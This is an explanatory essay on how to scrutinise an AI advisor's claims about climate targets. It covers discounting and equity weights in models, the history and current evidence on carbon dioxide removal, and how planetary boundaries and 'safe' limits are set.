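The 2024 version of DICE meets the 2 °C target without net-negative emissions before 2120. It covers more greenhouse gases, uses new climate equations, and optimistically assumes that every country cooperates from 2025. Barrage and Nordhaus now call 1.5 °C "infeasible", which they say would require output to fall by around 75 per cent or emission cuts to speed up implausibly. So a minister who hears the sample claim should ask which model and version it comes from, and which discount rate it uses.

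### People who are alive now but far away

The same assumption about extra euros applies between countries. If people in a rich region consume €50,000 a year each and people in a poor region €5,000, an extra euro is worth ten times as much to the poorer person when η is 1, and about 32 times as much when η is 1.5. In a model that maximises total well-being across both regions, the best policy is therefore to move money from the rich region to the poor one until their incomes are equal, whatever happens to the climate.

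Many modellers want to avoid this result because they are studying climate policy in a world where rich countries don't share their incomes on that scale. They therefore use Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, which multiply each region's well-being by the inverse of the well-being an extra euro adds there. The weight is proportional to c<sup>η</sup>. In the example with η at 1, the well-being of a person in the rich region gets ten times the weight of that of a person in the poor region. This cancels out the tenfold greater benefit of an extra euro in the poor region, so an extra euro counts the same everywhere and transfers no longer produce any gain in the model.

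The weights have a reasonable purpose, since a model that recommended equalising incomes worldwide would be little help to a minister planning energy policy. They also let modellers find where emissions cuts cost least. But they make the treatment of inequality inconsistent. When the model compares generations, it gives a euro less weight if it goes to someone richer, which weakens the case for helping future people because they are expected to be richer. It doesn't make this adjustment when comparing countries today. Anyone who accepts the adjustment between generations needs a reason to reject it between countries.

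Without Negishi weights, the results depend on whether the model allows transfers. If it does, the optimal policy includes very large ones. If it doesn't, the optimal policy has rich regions make more expensive cuts than poor ones, because a euro of cost hurts rich regions less. Damage in poor regions also counts for more. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does €10 of damage in each of the two regions. With Negishi weights, the total is €20. Equity weights keep the higher value of a poor person's euro. With these weights and η at 1, the total is €110 measured in the rich region's euros, or €11 measured in the poor region's. Both figures reflect the same judgment, but an advisor who compares the €11 with costs that the rich region pays will badly understate the damage.

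The German Environment Agency uses equity weights, which is another reason its figures are high. Other analyses do not address how to weight losses in rich and poor countries. DICE treats the world as a single region with one average income, so a loss counts the same whether it falls on Norway or Niger. Manski objects more generally that using discounted world output to measure welfare takes an explicit position on future generations but ignores how income is distributed among people alive today. In WITCH, each of 13 regions maximises its own welfare, so no region accepts a loss to benefit another.

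These choices affect feasibility claims most when an option depends on somebody else's money. A poor region might be unable to afford to close its coal plants early, but could do so easily if a rich region paid part of the bill. A model that leaves out such transfers can't show this. If the AI advisor says such a region cannot meet a target, the minister should ask whether the analysis included payments from outside the region.

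## Check which options were assumed and which were left out

A model may leave out more than payments between countries. An option can be missing from advice because nobody put it on the list, even though it never failed a test. Suppose somebody in the invented country works out a fourth plan, the Insulation plan, which cuts the energy that homes and factories use. It costs €50 billion, causes 30,000 sudden job losses and needs no large-scale carbon removal. It satisfies the cap of 50,000 job losses that ruled out the Rapid plan, and it costs €10 billion less than the Gradual plan. If only the first three plans were listed, an AI advisor could correctly report that the country can't meet its target without large-scale removal. Adding the Insulation plan would make that report false, even if everyone accepted the cap.

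A list can also include an option that nobody has shown to work at the scale needed. For example, the Gradual plan relies on carbon removal forty years from now, as do most published pathways to 2 °C.

### How carbon removal became standard

In 2001, Obersteiner, Möllersten and others proposed burning crops for energy and burying the CO2 (BECCS) to bring CO2 concentrations back down. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how BECCS then became central to climate scenarios.

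Until 2007, the IPCC's main scenarios started with stories about society, such as faster industrialisation, and worked out the emissions that would follow. For the next assessment, modellers instead fixed how much extra heat greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, measured in watts per square metre, and looked for ways to reach that level. The lowest candidate was 2.6 watts, which people came to associate with the 2 °C target. Only one team had produced such a pathway, and even that team doubted it was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would prescribe policy, because governments would never get to consider that future.

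A committee checked the pathway's assumptions, logic and calculations, and four modelling exercises, all relying on BECCS, reproduced the result. This showed that the first team hadn't made an arithmetic mistake, but it was much weaker evidence that anyone could build BECCS on that scale, because every team had assumed it could be built. Beck and Mahony point out that the tests covered technical soundness and reproducibility, whereas the older scenarios also had to be socially plausible.

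In 2018, Joeri Rogelj and others published 1.5 °C scenarios in which the world removes between 150 and 1,200 billion tonnes of CO2 over the century. The upper figure equals about 34 years of emissions at the rate then. In most runs, the world removes 5 to 15 billion tonnes a year. A literature review by Fuss and colleagues that same year put the sustainable potential of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) at 0.5 to 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050. Land is a major reason for the difference. In many 2 °C scenarios, 500 to 1,000 million hectares of pasture and other natural land become forest or cropland by 2100. All of today's cropland covers about 1,500 million hectares.

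Models use so much removal partly because BECCS supplies energy as well as removing CO2, and because high discount rates make later removal look cheap. Most of these models also assume perfect foresight. They compute the cheapest plan as if a planner already knew which technologies would work in 2070 and so had no reason to insure against failure.

### From "the model uses it" to "the target requires it"

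Fuss and colleagues found that 2 °C scenarios used nearly as much carbon dioxide removal as 1.5 °C scenarios. If removal were a last resort, the scenarios with the easier target should have needed much less of it. Neumann (2026) reports the same pattern in *How carbon dioxide removal lost its way*. When the target was looser, the scenarios still included the removal and allowed more emissions. The amount of removal depended much more on how ambitious near-term cuts were than on the temperature target.

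Neumann traced claims about carbon removal through about 50 sources in five sectors to find out why so many people believe that the world must durably remove 10 billion tonnes a year by 2050. The figure came from collections of IPCC scenarios and was above their median. Campaign groups and companies repeated it without its conditions and began to present it as a requirement. Scenarios with much less removal existed, but few people passed them on. If an AI advisor learns from all these documents, its training data will probably contain the figure far more often than the conditions.

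Politicians can also leave out a condition when they quote a target. In 2014, the IPCC reported that emissions in its 2 °C scenarios were 40 to 70 per cent lower in 2050 than in 2010, and near or below zero in 2100. It also warned that large-scale carbon dioxide removal was uncertain. Before the Paris climate summit, the G7 countries adopted the 40 to 70 per cent figure without mentioning removal. Anyone who read only the G7 statement would have thought that cuts of this size were enough.

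Beck and Mahony argue that such pathways help to create the politics they are presented as only describing. The 2.6-watt pathway supported the view that governments could still meet the 2 °C target, which encouraged them to adopt it in Paris. It also turned BECCS from a speculative idea into something governments seemed to need. This sequence is plausible, but Beck and Mahony don't measure whether any government cut its emissions less as a result.

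*A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test of how far the models' design determines the result. Most earlier scenarios applied the temperature limit only in 2100, so a model could exceed it for decades and then remove the excess CO2. Rogelj and colleagues instead set three things separately: the year in which net CO2 emissions reach zero, the total emitted before then, and the net removal each year afterwards. They tried net-zero dates of 2050, 2060 and 2070, and net removal from zero to about 11 billion tonnes a year.

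The same level of warming was compatible with a range from no net removal to more than 10 billion tonnes a year late in the century. The apparent link between strict targets and large late-century removal therefore came mostly from how modellers had designed the scenarios.

This doesn't show that the sample claim is false. Zero net removal means only that removal balances the remaining emissions, so a world that emits 5 billion tonnes a year and removes 5 billion also has zero net removal. When Rogelj and colleagues excluded carbon capture and storage from their model, no run produced a solution. But these runs used middle-of-the-road assumptions about society. Rogelj and colleagues mention other studies that reached lower warming by assuming less inequality and faster efficiency gains than in the past. The minister should ask whether anyone has tried those assumptions without carbon capture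 before treating "no solution" as final.

A 2018 review by Minx and colleagues contradicted the sample claim more directly, concluding that 2 °C scenarios did "not yet fundamentally depend on" large-scale negative emissions. That conclusion described the situation in 2018, and the world has since emitted about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so an advisor that cites it today should check it against newer scenarios.

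### If the assumption is wrong

In 2022, Hollnaicher, who argues for the "thick" conception of feasibility, applied the idea of inductive risk to carbon removal. Modellers can make two kinds of mistake.

If climate modelers assume large-scale carbon removal and it fails, governments that followed their pathways will have cut emissions too little. The world will have exceeded its carbon budget with no way to remove the excess. Later generations will live with the extra warming, and the harm will be worst for poor communities that did little to cause it.

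If modellers leave out carbon removal that would have worked, governments will cut emissions faster than necessary. In scenarios that limit carbon capture, median costs are about 2.5 times as high. Another study found that carbon prices today would have to double without removal. These costs fall mainly on people alive now, who have already used much of the carbon budget, and on countries with high emissions.

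Hollnaicher concludes that the first mistake is much worse, so modellers should demand strong evidence before assuming large-scale removal. If it is four times as bad, for example, the acceptance rule requires an 80 per cent chance that removal will be available.

Two further points support this conclusion. The 2.5 figure comes from limiting all carbon capture, including capture at fossil-fuel plants, so it probably overstates the cost of giving up only carbon removal. Money spent on faster cuts would also still be useful if removal works, because the world could then use removal to bring temperatures down further, whereas nobody can go back and make cuts that were skipped.

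But leaving removal out can also harm future people. A minister who learns that the target costs 2.5 times as much as expected, or that a model found no solution, may give up on the target. Emissions would then be higher than if the modellers had included removal. The present costs also may not fall on rich countries, because models often place cuts in poorer regions. Hollnaicher's division of the burden therefore depends on governments keeping the target and on rich countries paying their share.

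The right standard for accepting the assumption also depends on what the minister will do with it. The standard should be high if the minister would use carbon removal as an excuse to close coal mines more slowly, because the damage would be hard to repair if removal failed. It can be much lower if the minister is deciding whether to fund a test plant, since a failed test costs little and a successful one gives later governments another option.

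A high bar still allows for some removal, because the world is much more likely to remove 1 billion tonnes a year than 10 billion. A cautious planner could count on an amount near the bottom of the estimated range and treat anything more as a bonus.

### The modellers' reply

Modellers have good answers to this criticism. Meinshausen and Hare argued in 2007 that leaving out a technology is also a choice. Many modellers include carbon removal because they don't want their own opinion of it to decide the results. The philosopher Lenzi adds that the usually cautious IPCC described BECCS as a mature technology, so the burden of proof is on critics.

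This answer is right about exclusion, but including an option isn't automatically neutral, since somebody has to decide how much land BECCS can use and what crop yields to assume. Leaving out limits that protect food or nature is as much a value judgment as adding them, because the model then treats the land as available. Some modellers have resisted adding such limits because they thought this would bring values into the model and make it less scientific.

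The second answer is that pathways are projections, not forecasts. They describe what would happen under certain assumptions. Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026) write in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* that such scenarios "are not designed to be predictions". If a modeller states that a pathway assumes 10 billion tonnes of removal a year, the result may be correct even if nobody builds the plants.

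That defence works for assumptions readers can see, but less well for crop yields, capture rates and land rules deep inside a model. It also can't help readers compare worlds with and without an option when nearly every scenario includes it. Gidden and colleagues counted the removal methods in three sets of scenarios.

| Scenario set | Number of scenarios | With BECCS | With direct air capture | With enhanced weathering |
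|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the IPCC's latest assessment | 540 | 96% | 27% | 1% |
| With later studies added | 630 | 95% | 34% | 2% |
| New set, 2026 | 24 | 100% | 96% | 83% |

Enhanced weathering means spreading crushed rock that absorbs CO2. The 2026 figures count the methods each model can represent, whether or not a scenario uses them. An AI advisor that reports "96 per cent of scenarios use BECCS" is mostly describing which methods modellers had available.

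### Options that models rarely try

In *From Zero to Hero*, Fuhrman, McJeon and colleagues (2019) found that the 1.5 °C scenarios behind the IPCC's 2018 report included almost no carbon removal methods except bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and new forests. Modellers had left out other methods mainly because their models lacked the necessary industries or natural processes. They also regarded estimates for these methods as speculative because nobody was using them commercially. But Fuhrman and colleagues estimated that BECCS was removing no carbon at the time, so this second reason should have excluded BECCS too.

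Scenarios that rely on deep cuts in energy demand have been less common. The best-known example is the low energy demand scenario by Grubler and colleagues (2018), which stays below 1.5 °C without BECCS by assuming the world uses far less energy than today. The IPCC included it in its 2018 report, but as an alternative to the usual approach. Scenarios in which rich countries stop pursuing economic growth are rarer still, although Hickel, Keyßer, Lenzen and others have called for them.

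The way modellers build scenarios explains much of this. They usually choose a path for population and economic growth before the run starts, so lower growth can't emerge as a solution. They then use a carbon price as the main lever. A price can make a heat pump cheaper than a boiler, but it is much worse at representing changes in what people want. Beck and Mahony conclude that this approach has pushed behavioural and social change to the margins. Large transfers to poor countries are missing for a related reason. Modellers can use a least-cost model to work out where the world should cut emissions without specifying who pays, and Negishi weights cancel any gain from transfers.

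Anyone who applies a strict standard to removal should apply it to these options too. People may refuse to use less energy, and a government that plans for lower demand may end up short of power stations. Hollnaicher accepts that the uncertainty could be just as great but argues that the risk differs, partly because low demand depends on social constraints, which people can change, while removal depends more on environmental ones. This argument is only partly convincing, because people can be very hard to persuade.

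The stronger reason is timing. If energy demand doesn't fall as planned, the government will find out within a few years and can build more wind turbines. But if carbon removal fails in 2065, the emissions it was supposed to offset will already be in the air.

### What the newest scenarios and measurements show

For the 2026 set, Gidden and colleagues asked eight modelling teams to run the same three scenarios. In the "highest ambition" scenario, every country cuts emissions as fast as the modellers think feasible and sustainable. Warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C, and median removal in 2050 is 8.8 billion tonnes a year (range 6.5 to 13.3 billion). Emission cuts make up 84 per cent of the total effort up to net zero. Another scenario delays the extra ambition by ten years, which raises peak warming by about 0.15 °C and median removal in 2100 from 15.3 to 23.6 billion tonnes a year.

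The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal, the assessment that contains the study, instructed the teams to include every removal method their models could represent. None of the three scenarios tests how well the world could do without those methods. All the runs with the highest ambition use more than a billion tonnes of removal a year, but because of this design, that result gives the sample claim less support than it seems to.

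The target was also stricter than the minister's. Gidden and colleagues count a scenario as compatible with the Paris Agreement only if warming returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. Much of the removal after 2050 lowers the temperature from a peak that is already below 2 °C. An advisor who uses the 15.3 billion tonnes to support a claim about 2 °C is using a figure for a different target.

The claim that some removal is needed has better support. Flying, farming and heavy industry will probably keep emitting greenhouse gases, and something has to balance those emissions for temperatures to stop rising. The amount of removal needed depends on how much people cut those emissions, including by flying less or eating differently. The 2026 teams considered energy efficiency, and some scenarios include changes in diet.

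In the *Executive summary* of the same assessment, Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) compare the median of 8.8 billion tonnes with the 3.6 billion that countries have pledged for 2050. They call the difference of 5.2 billion the "CDR gap" and label the scenario amounts as "required", alongside ambitious emission cuts. The pledges are below every Paris-compatible scenario, but the gap ranges from 2.9 to 9.7 billion tonnes across the models. A reader who remembers only "a gap of 5.2 billion tonnes" has turned a model result into a requirement, as in the history that Neumann traced.

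Actual removal is much smaller, and nearly all of it comes from forests. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that new and restored forests took up 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year between 2014 and 2023. All newer methods together removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025, a thousandth as much. BECCS accounted for 0.51 million tonnes, from three ethanol plants in the United States. The largest of them stopped injecting CO2 for almost a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir.

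These figures show that the sample claim is too vague. If "large-scale" means more than a billion tonnes a year and forests count, the world already has large-scale removal. Doing without it would mean removing less than today, which a critic of BECCS is unlikely to want. The advisor should say which methods it means and whether it means new removal or the total.

The evidence on growth is mixed. Newer methods would have to grow by about 35 per cent a year for 25 years to reach the 2026 scenarios' median of 3.5 billion tonnes in 2050. They grew by 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, mostly because of biochar, a charcoal added to soil. Keeping up that rate for decades would put them among the fastest-growing climate technologies, such as solar panels and electric cars.

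BECCS itself is doing worse. It removed less CO2 in 2025 than in 2023, mainly because of the pause at the largest plant. Plants now running or under construction could remove 4.8 million tonnes a year by 2030, compared with about 20 million in the scenarios. Even 4.8 million may be optimistic, because an earlier edition of the assessment projected that newer methods would remove over 11 million tonnes in 2025, more than five times what they achieved. A major reason for that shortfall was that local opposition held up a pipeline for CO2 from 30 ethanol plants. Few models include this kind of obstacle.

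What counts as removal also depends on assumptions. If an ethanol plant would have operated anyway, 87 to 98 per cent of the CO2 it captures may count as removed. If analysts include the emissions from growing the crops, changing land use and making the fuel, some plants emit more than they capture. An advisor that adds up the tonnes captured could therefore include in its total a plant that makes warming worse.

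### Questions for an AI's list of options

The minister can start by asking the AI advisor what each plan assumes will be available, how much and by what year, and how much exists now. For the Gradual plan, the advisor should compare the removal it needs with what similar plants have achieved. Announced capacity isn't enough, since companies have recently built only about a fifth of what they planned.

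Omitted options are harder to find, because a list doesn't show what is missing. The minister can ask the advisor to change one assumption at a time, such as by ruling out BECCS or assuming lower energy demand, slower growth, or help from abroad, and look for a plan that still meets the target. Where the advisor finds no plan, it should say whether a study tried and failed to find one or whether it found no study at all. An AI system could still repeat the gaps in the literature or add its own preference for incremental options, so the minister should also ask people such as building engineers and mining unions for suggestions.

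The last question is who pays if an assumption fails, and how soon anyone would know.

| What the plan counts on | When failure would become clear | Who would bear much of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon removal in forty years | After the emissions have happened | Later generations, especially in poor countries |
| A fall in energy demand this decade | Within a few years | People alive now, who would need more clean power |
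| Payments from rich countries | When a payment doesn't arrive | The poorer country that has already closed its coal plants |

The answers can change the plan as well as the choice between plans. If the minister prefers the Gradual plan, parliament could set a deadline for the first removal plants to be working, and require the remaining mines to close sooner if the plants miss it. People alive now would then bear part of the risk that the original plan leaves to their descendants.

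## Check who decided what counts as safe

The sample claim also contains a limit, 2 °C, that people chose rather than found in nature. In the late 1990s the German Advisory Council on Global Change proposed "guard rails" for the climate, including a maximum warming of 2 °C. As Biermann and Kim (2020) recount in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, the council openly described its approach as the "normative stipulation of non-tolerable risks", meaning that it was choosing which risks to rule out. Governments accepted the limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement, so a minister can find out who chose it and with what authority.

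Other limits are harder to trace. An AI advisor might reject a plan because it exceeds "the safe level of CO2" or breaches "planetary boundaries". A planetary boundary is a proposed limit on human pressure on one of nine processes that help keep the Earth stable, such as the climate, the water cycle and the ozone layer. The Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and 28 others proposed the first set in 2009. The website of the Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual report on the boundaries, calls them "scientifically defined guardrails". Much of the work behind them is science, but setting them also required somebody to decide how much risk is too much.

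### How scientists build a boundary

*Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) is the latest full update of the framework. The table follows its method for CO2, measured in parts per million (ppm) of the air.

| Step | For CO2 | Measurement or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a process | Climate change | A choice, based on evidence about what regulates the planet |
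| Choose a control variable, the quantity to track | CO2 in the air | A choice between several possible measures |
| Choose a reference state | The Holocene, with about 280 ppm | The 280 is a measurement, but using the Holocene as the standard is a choice |
| Estimate where risk rises | From 350 to 450 ppm | Mostly evidence, with expert judgment about both ends |
| Place the boundary | 350 ppm | A choice about risk |
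| Compare it with today | 426 ppm | Measurement |

The Holocene is the period since the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. From the beginnings of farming until the Industrial Revolution, the average global temperature varied by only about half a degree either way. Richardson and colleagues use the Holocene as their reference because it is the only state of the planet that civilisations have known. Wanting to keep such conditions is a value judgment that hardly anybody would dispute, but it doesn't determine the boundary. The CO2 limit of 350 ppm is well above the Holocene level because Richardson and colleagues expect the Earth to absorb some disturbance and still stay in a Holocene-like state.

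An earlier version of the framework called the range from 350 to 450 ppm the "zone of uncertainty". Richardson and colleagues renamed it the "zone of increasing risk" because it reflects more than scientific uncertainty. The new name makes it easier to see that setting a limit involves a choice. More research might eventually resolve uncertainty about where a danger begins, but if the danger grows gradually, people still have to decide where to set the limit, even when research has shown how fast it grows. Richardson and colleagues apply the precautionary principle and set the limit at the bottom of the range.

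### One measurement, two verdicts

Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* that the latest CO2 concentration is a record 426 ppm. The table compares it with each level that someone might call the limit.

| Line | CO2 (ppm) | Today's 426 ppm is |
|---|---|---|
| Level before industry | 280 | 146 above |
| Planetary boundary | 350 | 76 above |
| High-risk line since 2015 | 450 | 24 below |
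| High-risk line in 2009 | 550 | 124 below |

The world left the safe range in 1987 if the planetary boundary is the limit. Someone who accepts any level up to the high-risk line could say from the same measurement that the world is still within the limit. It would stay there for about another ten years at the average rate of increase since 2009.

Someone can also set the limit partway through the zone. If they set it a fraction k of the way through, the limit is 350 + 100k ppm, and today's concentration of 426 ppm exceeds it if k is below 0.76. In 2009, the zone ended at 550 ppm, so the limit would have been 350 + 200k, and 426 ppm would have exceeded it only if k was below 0.38. For someone who always chose the midpoint, the limit fell from 450 to 400 ppm when the framework's researchers lowered the high-risk line. They lowered it because of new evidence about the risks, which is a good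 reason, but no evidence could determine which k to choose.

A low k makes sense if wrongly calling a concentration safe is much worse than wrongly calling it dangerous. This is the problem of inductive risk again. A country that cuts its emissions too fast can slow down later, but melted ice sheets won't grow back in any period that matters to a government. Fast cuts also harm people, though, and the framework leaves that harm out of the calculation.

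Richardson and colleagues estimate that 350 ppm corresponds to about 1 °C of warming and 450 ppm to about 2 °C. The limit in the sample claim is therefore at the opposite end of the zone from the planetary boundary, and an AI advisor that calls both "the safe limit" is mixing up two very different attitudes to risk. Staying below 450 ppm requires stopping the concentration from rising much further, while returning to 350 ppm requires lowering it by 76 ppm, and people would have to remove whatever carbon the oceans and forests don't absorb. The sample claim would be much easier to defend if an advisor used the stricter limit without saying so.

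### Different measures and the latest count

The choice of control variable can matter as much as the cut-off. *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity's future on Earth* (Rockström, Donges and colleagues, 2024) lists the variables the framework has used since 2009. For two boundaries, switching to a new variable reversed the assessment of whether the boundary had been crossed.

| Boundary | Original measure and limit | Value | Later measure and limit | Value |
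|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh water | Water that people consume, at most 4,000 km³ a year | 2,600 (within) | Land where people have disturbed river flows, at most 10.2% | 18.2% (crossed) |
| Land | Land turned into cropland, at most 15% | 11.7% (within) | Original forest still standing, at least 75% | 62% (crossed) |

The later measures are probably better. Forests affect the climate more directly than the area of cropland does, and a global total for water can hide rivers that have run dry. But an advisor that compares the number of crossed boundaries over time has to allow for these changes. The count was three in 2009, four in 2015, six in 2023 and seven in 2025. Land and fresh water were first counted as crossed when their measures changed. Synthetic chemicals and other "novel entities" were added when researchers first set a limit for them, zero releases without adequate safety testing.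 The world has also got worse by most of these measures, so changes in definition explain only part of the rise.

*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026) gives the latest count of planetary boundaries crossed, which is still seven of nine. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate change, damage to the living world, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, and novel entities as high risks. Land, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. The ozone layer and airborne particles are still within their limits.

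Climate change is rated high-risk even though the carbon dioxide level, 426 ppm, is below the high-risk line of 450. This is probably because the climate boundary has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which measures how much extra energy the planet traps. Its high-risk line is 1.5 watts per square metre, and the value in 2023 was 2.91. An advisor could therefore describe the same climate as an "increasing" or a "high" risk, depending on which variable it quotes.

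One of the boundaries for the living world, which limits how much of the yearly growth of land plants people may harvest or prevent, has a different problem. Richardson and colleagues estimate that people take 30 per cent of normal Holocene growth. The figure is 23.5 per cent when measured against what would grow today without human land use, because extra CO2 makes plants grow faster. The researchers prefer the Holocene baseline because they want the extra growth to keep storing carbon. They point to the declining state of nature as a sign that the present share is already far too high, and provisionally set the boundary at 10 per cent. That is a reasonable inference, but because the decline was part of the reason for putting the boundary there, an AI advisor can't cite the crossed boundary as further evidence of that decline.

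### Thresholds in nature and limits that people set

A threshold, or tipping point, is a level of pressure at which a natural system begins to change by itself. For example, above a certain temperature an ice sheet will go on melting even if warming stops. Thresholds exist regardless of what people think, although scientists may not know exactly where they are. A boundary is a line that people draw, and where there is a threshold, they can draw it some distance before, like a fence near a cliff. Pickering and Persson (2019), in *Democratising planetary boundaries*, point out that science can help to locate the threshold, but how far before it to set the boundary depends on how much risk people accept.

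Many planetary boundaries have no known tipping point. In 2017, the biologist José Montoya and colleagues described the framework as a theory of tipping points, objected that no evidence supports one for biodiversity, and said the framework promoted "pernicious policies". Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* that they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity. They assume that most of the nine processes have no global threshold, and they don't set the boundary at the threshold even where there is evidence of one. They include biodiversity because living things help to regulate the climate and the water cycle.

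They are right that their critics attacked a claim they hadn't made. But without a threshold, it is harder to justify putting the boundary in any particular place. The framework puts the natural rate of extinction at 1 species per million each year, the boundary at 10 and the high-risk line at 100. The neat factors of ten suggest that these numbers are rough judgments. Today's rate is above 100, so the verdict would be the same with a boundary of 5 or 50, and a minister need not worry much about the exact figure. If the rate were 20, the choice between 5 and 50 would change the verdict.

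Montoya and colleagues also worried that people would feel free to damage nature as long as they stayed within the limits. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen call this bizarre. They point out that after governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, the world returned within the ozone boundary and stayed there. That is a fair answer about governments but less so about computer models, because a model that looks for the cheapest plan will use up everything a constraint allows if doing so saves money. With a constraint of 450 ppm, a plan scores no better for stopping at 400, although the risk is lower. To account for the risk below the limit, an AI advisor has to include it in the objective as well.

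### Who should draw the line

Biermann and Kim's main concern is who decides what counts as safe. Almost all of the 29 people who proposed the original boundaries were natural scientists, and the group did not systematically ask governments or citizens for their views. The group acknowledged at the time that deciding how far to stay from danger requires "normative judgments" about how a society should handle risk. Biermann and Kim say this admission did not change how the group worked.

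Biermann and Kim illustrate the problem with a limit on pollution in a lake or river. Policymakers who set the limit as a target can weigh clean water against other needs. But if experts present the same number as a natural boundary, policymakers can only obey or break it, which shifts power from them to the experts. This shift hardly matters for the ozone layer, because few people object to restoring it completely, but it matters more for land and water, where people's livelihoods depend on the limit. For example, a rule that the world must keep 75 per cent of its original forest mainly restricts countries that still have forests, while European countries that cleared theirs centuries ago already have the farmland.

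Rockström and his co-authors have described the framework's boundaries in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 review, Rockström and colleagues write that they set boundaries "purely on biophysical grounds", without considering human needs or what is feasible. But Pickering and Persson quote a 2011 article in which Steffen, Rockström and Costanza call the position of a boundary "a normative judgment, informed by science". Perhaps the later statement means only that nobody relaxed a boundary because it would be expensive to respect. That would be a good rule for keeping feasibility out of a judgment about safety, but the result would still depend on values, because choosing to be cautious is also a value judgment.

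The geographer Noel Castree makes a related criticism in a discussion hosted by the Great Transition Initiative, a forum on the global future. He agrees with Rockström that societies need to change fundamentally, but objects to deriving what people ought to do from facts about the world. This is easy to do. On the Planetary Health Check's website, for example, the statement that seven of nine boundaries "are breached" is followed immediately by "We have to act now." That conclusion also requires the premise that people should not accept this much risk. Most people would accept this premise, so they don't notice that it is missing. They would disagree much more about how fast to act and who should pay.

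Castree borrows the term "stealth issue advocacy" from the political scientist Roger Pielke for arguments that present a political choice as something science requires. Pielke thinks this does little harm when the facts are clear and people share the same goal, such as when a hurricane is approaching. When the facts are uncertain and people want different things, he thinks scientists should explain what their findings mean for a range of options. Planetary boundaries fall between these two cases. Nearly everyone wants a habitable planet, but a country that needs fertiliser to feed its people may accept more risk of polluted rivers than one that exports surplus food.

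The framework's 2015 update gives a partial answer. Biermann and Kim quote it as saying that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop", and that such decisions are political and must consider equity. Pickering and Persson (who helped write the original proposal) suggest a clearer division of labour. Experts would still propose boundaries and warn about risks they find unacceptable, provided they are open about their value judgments. Citizens and governments would then debate the warnings and negotiate "planetary targets", which could be stricter or looser than the boundaries. Biermann and Kim are not sure this would work in practice, and no existing institution gives the world's citizens much of a say. But an AI advisor can already use the distinction by telling the minister whether a limit is a proposal from experts or a target that governments have agreed to.

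### The "safe and just" limits

In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023) state their values much more openly. They first look for "safe" limits that would keep the planet stable, then ask whether people would still suffer significant harm within them, such as losing their lives, homes, incomes or food supply. Their standard of justice covers other species, past, present and future generations, and today's different countries and groups. Where the safe and just limits differ, they recommend the stricter one.

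For the climate, they publish a scale of risk for each question.

| Warming | Likelihood of passing tipping points | Exposure to significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 °C | Low | Moderate |
| 1–1.5 °C | Moderate | High |
| 1.5–2 °C | High | Very high |
| Above 2 °C | Very high | Very high |

Rockström, Gupta and colleagues set the safe limit at 1.5 °C. But at 1 °C, tens of millions of people were already exposed to extreme combinations of heat and humidity. At 1.5 °C, more than 200 million could face average temperatures that people have not lived with before, and more than 500 million could be exposed to long-term sea-level rise. The researchers conclude that the just limit should be 1 °C or lower if the world wants to avoid exposing tens of millions of people to significant harm.

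This claim is conditional, so readers who reject the condition can work out what follows from a different one. Someone who would tolerate exposing up to 200 million people to unprecedented heat would get a limit just below 1.5 °C. Taking the original condition literally would put the limit below 1 °C, since tens of millions were exposed even at that temperature. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues invite others to choose a different level of risk, and have published their code so that people can try other limits.

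Adding justice also tightened the limit for air pollution, because dirty air damages people's lungs at levels too low to disrupt the monsoon. The safe and just values are the same for several other limits, including those for river flows and phosphorus.

Rockström, Gupta and colleagues put the safe limit for warming at 1.5 °C. In the same year, Rockström was also an author of Richardson's update, which put the boundary for CO2 at a level that corresponds to about 1 °C. The two papers largely agree about the climate but differ in how much risk they allow. Richardson and colleagues set the limit where the risk starts to rise, while Rockström, Gupta and colleagues accept a moderate likelihood of passing tipping points to avoid a high one. A minister who knew only that both limits were called "safe" wouldn't know about this difference.

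The safe and just limits leave some value judgments unresolved. Rockström, Gupta and colleagues don't say what to do when the kinds of justice conflict, for example when protecting a forest for future generations takes land from poor people today. They mostly measure how many people are exposed to a hazard, not how well those people could cope with it. Experts also still made the choice, as members of the Earth Commission, an international scientific group with an independent nomination process.

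They accept that the world may not be able to return to 1 °C in the foreseeable future, but they keep the limit and conclude that people will need help to adapt and compensation for the harm. An AI advisor that dropped the 1 °C limit as "not feasible" would miss this conclusion, because the limit still shows who is being harmed even if nobody can meet it.

### Using a limit as a constraint

Suppose the minister asks the AI advisor for plans that "respect planetary boundaries". The world has already crossed seven of them, so if the advisor treats them as constraints that apply immediately, no plan will pass. It has to add a date for returning within each limit. The boundaries don't come with dates, so whoever sets the dates makes another choice about how much risk to accept and for how long.

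The boundaries can also conflict with each other. Biermann and Kim cite a study of the United States in which the cheapest energy mix compatible with the 2 °C target would still exceed five of the eight planetary boundaries examined. An advisor that enforced all eight would reject that mix. In the invented country, the Gradual plan's carbon removal might help to bring CO2 back towards 350 ppm, but if the plan relies on BECCS, growing the crops could take more forest, water and fertiliser. The minister needs to know which limits each plan would make easier to meet and which it would make harder, and a single verdict of "outside planetary boundaries" doesn't show this.

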